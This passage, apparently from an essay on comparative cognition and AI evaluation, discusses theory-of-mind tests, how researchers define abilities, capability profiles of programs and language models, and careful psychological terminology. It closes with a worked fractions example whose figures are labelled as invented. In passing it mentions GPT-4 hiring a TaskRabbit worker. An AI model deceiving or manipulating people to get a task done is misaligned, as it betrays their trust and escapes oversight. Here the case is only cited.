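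Models also receive the evidence in words. An ape has to notice that the actor has gone behind a barrier, while a model reads that he "didn't see" the move and may respond to that phrase. If the model then explains that Maxi is wrong because he was out, the gaming problem arises, since people write the same explanation. Apes avoid both problems because they can't read or explain, but this means researchers have to infer what apes understand from where they look or what they choose.

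A text-only model can't take the goggles test in its original form, because it has never looked through anything. But researchers can examine the middle step directly in a model, which they can't yet do in an ape. They could look for internal activity that carries information about what a character has seen, alter it, and check whether the model's predictions change about where the character will search, what she will say and whether she will be surprised. If one alteration changed all three appropriately, separate rules for each would be a poor explanation. The activity that Kouwenhoven and colleagues altered doesn't meet this standard, because it reflected the word "thinks" and not what a character had seen.

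### Disagreements about evidence and about meaning

Some of these disagreements are about evidence, and more data could settle them. Researchers could repeat the barrier experiment with more apes and choose a single measure in advance. They could also give Trott's stories to the strongest current models and let the models reason before answering.

Other disagreements would remain whatever the experiments showed. Call and Tomasello credit chimpanzees with a theory of mind, in a broad sense of the term, because they succeed in competitive settings, even though they have largely failed in cooperative ones. Penn and Povinelli reserve the term for an ability that works across very different situations. Buckner concludes that the sceptics' refusal to count the limited ability is fundamentally a claim about what the term means.

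The same thing happens with models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues write that theory of mind can fairly be attributed to a model only if the model does equally well whether the character's belief is true or false. Applied strictly, this standard would exclude the adults in their comparison, who did somewhat worse when the belief was true. Holding models to a standard that typical adults fail is anthropofabulation. A more reasonable standard would require the gap between a model's results on true and false beliefs to be no larger than people's. The OLMo 2 models in the table would still fail it when the story ends in "thinks".

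One way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart is to ask each side to predict the result of the next experiment. Someone who says that chimpanzees know what others see may predict a different result with mirrors than someone who says that chimpanzees track lines of sight, and an experiment can then help decide between them. If the two sides predict the same results for mirrors, blindfolds, barriers and every other case either can think of, they are arguing about what to call the ability.

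## Giving partial credit

Researchers who disagree about whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind can still agree that chimpanzees do better when they compete than when they cooperate. Buckner thinks both sides should move away from pass-or-fail tests and find out what each species can do across a range of problems. Rane and colleagues similarly suggest that AI researchers ask in which scenarios a model reasons logically and which features of those scenarios matter, rather than whether it can reason logically.

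A description of this kind doesn't remove the need for shared terms. Buckner warns that without them we would have a human psychology, a chimpanzee psychology and a raven psychology, and no way to say which abilities the species have in common. Someone still has to decide how much of an ability is enough for the term to apply.

### Two ways to have part of an ability

Pupils can be partly good at arithmetic in different ways. One can add but not multiply, while another can add on paper but gets confused in a shop. Buckner finds the same difference in the dispute over theory of mind.

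An ability can have parts, and an animal may have some without the others. For example, a chimpanzee might represent what others see but not what they believe. We could then say it has one part of a theory of mind. To support this claim, researchers need to test the two parts separately.

An ability can also vary in how reliable it is and in how many contexts it works. A chimpanzee might represent what a rival sees but not what a helpful partner sees. A tester would then credit it with the ability in competition, and would need to test the same component in many settings and with many cues.

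Povinelli and Vonk confused these two kinds of gradation when they were accused of treating theory of mind as all-or-nothing. They replied that they had always accepted degrees, but Buckner points out that they accepted only degrees of the component kind. They would credit a chimpanzee with part of a theory of mind even if it represented only what others see, as long as it did so about as flexibly as people do at their best.

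*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) further divides reliability into consistency over repeated trials, robustness when something disturbs the system, and flexibility in new conditions. The paper is about "awareness" in artificial systems, defined as using information to reach goals, whether or not the system is conscious. A model that answers a question correctly ten times in a row but fails when the question contains a spelling mistake is consistent but not robust.

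### Scope and power

Buckner proposes judging a definition by its scope, which is how many cases it covers, and its power, which is how much we learn about a case from knowing that the term applies. Suppose psychologists disagree about what "counting" means:

| Proposed definition | Scope | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a larger group of things from a smaller one | Infants, many animals and simple programs | Low, since a subject that can tell 2 from 10 may not be able to tell 7 from 8 |
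| Giving the exact number of things in a small group, however they are arranged | Most schoolchildren and perhaps a few trained animals | High, since such a subject should notice when one of eight sweets is missing |
| Explaining why counting works | Some adults | High for those adults, but no help in explaining how everyone else counts |

For most purposes, the middle definition strikes the best balance. Buckner adds that a definition that only people at their best can meet leaves us with a poor description of everything it excludes. Sceptics who reserve "theory of mind" for the richest ability have to call every other social skill "behaviour-reading", a category so loose that it can explain almost any result after the fact.

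The best balance also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what makes humans unique may need a stricter definition than someone looking for an animal in which to study a human disorder, and Buckner considers both aims legitimate.

### Starting from the human case

Researchers usually begin with an ability they know from people, but this doesn't commit them to a human standard. Boyle (2023) explains why in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*. She uses the term "investigative kind" for a group of things that seem to belong together for a reason researchers haven't yet found.

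Polar bears were once such a group. People noticed big white bears in the Arctic and classed them together before they knew what the bears had in common. Geneticists later classified them by ancestry and interbreeding, and ecologists by their place in an ecosystem. The two classifications differ on the ABC island bears, which are brown-coloured and descend from both polar bears and brown bears. Boyle concludes that they are polar bears genetically but not ecologically. Both classifications still include the white bears that people first grouped together.

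A search can start from human empathy in the same way. Rats will free a trapped cagemate, sometimes even when this leaves them worse off. Sceptics want evidence that the rats are responding to the other rat's distress, for instance that they would move away if that calmed the trapped rat. But people sometimes hug a friend who would rather not be touched, and we still call that empathy.

Boyle argues that the right classification depends on what researchers are trying to explain. Researchers who want to understand disorders of human empathy need animals whose empathy has a similar biological basis, but those who want to know why unrelated species evolve similar abilities don't need that similarity.

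The search can also change how we see the human ability. Psychologists looked in animals for "insight", the sudden solution of a problem after being stuck. Robert Epstein used associative learning to explain apparently insightful behaviour in pigeons, then applied the same approach to people. Some researchers now suspect that the "aha!" moment is only a feeling that can accompany many ways of solving a problem.

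Boyle doubts that researchers can avoid these problems by breaking each ability into its mechanisms and checking for them one at a time, because they need an account of the ability before they can list its parts. Deciding whether a person and a cuttlefish share a mechanism may also be as hard as deciding whether they share an ability.

### Can people lower the bar at will?

If the definition of understanding depends partly on the purpose, someone could choose a purpose that lets a machine they favour qualify. A company might say that, for its purposes, a chatbot "understands your feelings" if it replies with a sympathetic sentence.

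Buckner would reject this because a definition has to fit the descriptions by which people recognize the term. A theory of mind, for instance, must represent others' mental states and thereby help its owner predict or explain what they do. A program that prints "I'm so sorry" whatever the user types does neither. Boyle's conditions also rule out such a definition. A category must include the human cases that started the search, and it must support better predictions and explanations in its field than any alternative. Knowing that something produces sympathetic sentences lets us predict little except that it will produce more of them.

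These limits still leave room for borderline cases and for disagreement about which purpose matters. A more serious abuse is to apply a word under a lenient definition and then draw conclusions that only a strict one supports. If "counting" means telling larger groups from smaller ones, showing that a subject can count doesn't show that it could check the stock in a warehouse. Testers can prevent this by stating the purpose and the standard for passing before they see the results, as Gilestro asks sceptics to do.

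### Working out abilities from many tasks

Even with a definition, a single failure rarely shows which ability is missing. In Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena for tests like those used with animals, a program has to find a reward. If the reward is behind a wall, the program must keep track of it while it is hidden, remember where it is and find a way there.

In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 programs on the same tests. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children did better at making detours and finding hidden objects. Both groups did badly at using tools. These four results are more informative than an overall score.

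Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, developed a way to estimate several abilities at once from one program's results:

1. Describe each task by its demands, such as how small and how far away the reward is.
2. Write formulas for how abilities and demands combine to produce success.
3. Use Bayes' rule to estimate which levels of ability would best explain the program's passes and failures.
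4. Predict its results on tasks left out of the calculation, and check them.

Leaving out random noise, the main formula for their simplest case is:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{sees the reward})\times P(\text{reaches it})$$

The probabilities multiply because good eyesight can't make up for being unable to move. If a program has a 50% chance of seeing a small reward and a 90% chance of reaching it, it should succeed 45% of the time. A program that finds large, distant rewards but misses small, close ones probably has poor eyesight, since it has shown that it can travel.

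Burden and colleagues applied the method to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics competition, using 69 tasks. One entrant, Juohmaru, solved 54% of them and did worse as rewards got smaller and further away. The method estimated its navigation ability at 2.5 on a scale that ended at 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the estimate was rough. For entrants that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, the method predicted results on the omitted tasks better than their overall success rates did.

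Nobody knew the entrants' true abilities, so Burden and colleagues also ran a blind test. One team invented 30 imaginary programs with known strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on tests of object permanence. A second team, which didn't know how the programs worked, described about 75% of them correctly. It was especially good at identifying programs that could keep track of hidden objects but had some other weakness.

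However, the method didn't detect the "fraudsters", which followed rules such as going to the last place where they had seen the reward. It also misjudged a program that could keep track of objects hidden under cups but seldom of objects hidden in other ways. The formulas didn't include the type of task, and the cup tests were the only hidden-object tests without platforms, so the method attributed the failures to poor object permanence and trouble with platforms. A profile can therefore be wrong if the tester leaves out an important demand, and control tests are still necessary to rule out narrower strategies.

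### Profiles of language models

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to language models. They rate questions on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions and examples of each level. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

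To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand and find the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this level was 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. The model still misses some questions below 4.3, but its chance of success rises as the questions get easier.

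Llama got 62% of those natural science questions right. If a tester repeated the hardest ones 500 times, its average would drop below 40%, but its estimated ability would stay at 4.3. The effect of question difficulty on average scores may explain some contradictory headlines. Researchers have disagreed about whether AI can reason because their tests demanded very different levels of the same abilities, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, which reports the study's publication in *Nature* in April 2026.

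Among the 15 models tested, none of them recent, knowledge scores depended mostly on size. Models that used long chains of thought did better at reasoning and, perhaps surprisingly, at understanding other minds. A program that used the ratings to predict a model's success was more accurate than rival methods on unfamiliar kinds of tasks. But the scales describe demands that people recognize, so they may miss obstacles that only models face, such as numbers split badly into tokens. A scale for how unusual a question is helps to reveal memorized answers, though a model could still use a narrow rule to answer questions it had never seen.

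A profile of a model's abilities is different from a measure of how humanlike it is. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 psychology experiments. Many of the experiments had no correct answer, such as those asking how much blame someone deserves. On a measure where 1 means a perfect match with people's average answers, the best model scored 0.59 on experiments that used text. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other gave 0.93. The models clearly answered differently from people, but treating that difference as a lack of ability would be anthropocentric bias.

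### Choosing the words

A tester may know where an ability holds without knowing what produces it. Rane and colleagues call the meerkats' teaching "functional", a label meant for behaviour that meets every criterion for an ability except those about mechanism.

The label "functional" covers only doubt about the mechanism. If a model passes belief tests only when the story ends in a particular way, "functional theory of mind" still credits it with too much, because the behaviour is too narrow. "Functional" also doesn't mean "fake", since later research may find the missing mechanism.

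Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, accept some psychological words. "Memory", for example, has a well-known technical meaning in computing and causes little confusion. They are more worried about terms such as "agency", "perception" and "theory of mind", which psychologists have argued over for decades. Readers may assume that an AI researcher who uses one has met the standards of evidence that psychologists apply to animals. Such terms can also have moral or legal implications. A program described as an "intrinsically motivated agent" may sound as if it has desires and is responsible for its actions.

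Shevlin and Halina illustrate careful use with ToMnet, a 2018 program that learned to predict how simple simulated agents would move around a grid and passed a false-belief test. Psychologists would say that ToMnet was reading behaviour. Shevlin and Halina think this makes the result more interesting, because it showed that behaviour-reading alone can be enough to pass, which anyone who simply announced that a machine had a theory of mind would have missed.

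They also suggest inventing new terms for abilities with an unfamiliar mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Machine vision, for example, can outperform people on some medical images but make mistakes no person would. Boyle is more cautious about new terms, because separate words can hide a connection between two abilities. A familiar word with a stated limit, such as "recognizes tumours in X-rays of adults", often avoids both problems.

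### What receives the credit

People often say that "the AI" passed a test without saying which system they mean. Gilestro distinguishes among base models, which have only learned to predict text, models trained further to act as assistants, and systems that can use tools. He makes his strongest claims about intelligence for systems with tools, and he claims very little for base models.

Suppose a system adds twenty-digit numbers with a calculator. The system can add them, but this doesn't show that the language model inside it could add them alone. The model deserves credit for recognizing that it needed the calculator and entering the right numbers. If a person does some of the work, as the researcher did when GPT-4 hired the TaskRabbit worker, the person and the model share the credit.

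The whole system can also do worse than its parts, for example when a bank's software leaves out the commas its model needs. Meertens and colleagues similarly point out that testing one drone tells us little about what a swarm can do. A verdict should therefore name the version of the model, its instructions and any tools it had.

### A profile for fractions

Testers could give a trained assistant fraction problems to solve without a calculator. They would write new questions in five contexts, then a second version of each question with different details, such as numbers or names. They would decide in advance to call a skill reliable if the assistant got at least 90% right on both versions. The figures are invented.

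| Context | First version | Changed details | Extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written sums, such as 2/3 + 1/4 | 98% | 97% | None needed |
| Changing the amounts in a recipe | 95% | 93% | None needed |
| Reading fractions from a picture of a number line | 41% | 40% | It reads whole numbers from similar pictures only 45% of the time |
| Finding the mistake in a pupil's work | 88% | 61% | The changed version contains less common mistakes |
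| Comparing fractions of different amounts | 35% | 34% | It works out each amount correctly 97% of the time when asked separately |

In a question of the last kind, Ana might spend half of her $12 and Ben two thirds of his $6, and the assistant has to say who spent more. Ana spent $2 more, but the assistant often answers "Ben" because two thirds is more than a half. It can calculate both amounts, so what it lacks is a component of understanding fractions, which is taking account of what each one is a fraction of.

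The assistant is unreliable at finding pupils' mistakes. It can find common ones but often misses others. The number-line result is poor evidence either way, because the assistant can barely read the pictures. Its 71% average on the first versions would hide all these differences.

| Kind of verdict | Wording |
|---|---|
| Over-attributing | "The assistant understands fractions." |
| Under-attributing | "The assistant doesn't understand fractions and only repeats sums it has seen." |
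| Supported by the profile | "Without a calculator, this version of the assistant calculates reliably with fractions in new sums and recipes. It finds common mistakes better than unusual ones, and when it compares fractions it often ignores the amounts they are fractions of. We don't know whether it can place fractions on a number line, or how it does its calculations." |

On this evidence, a cook could use the assistant to halve a recipe, but a teacher shouldn't rely on it to explain why Ana spent more than Ben. The testers could settle one of the open questions by describing the number lines in words. If the assistant then placed 95% of the fractions correctly, the testers would add number lines to the contexts where it is reliable and note that it needs a written description.
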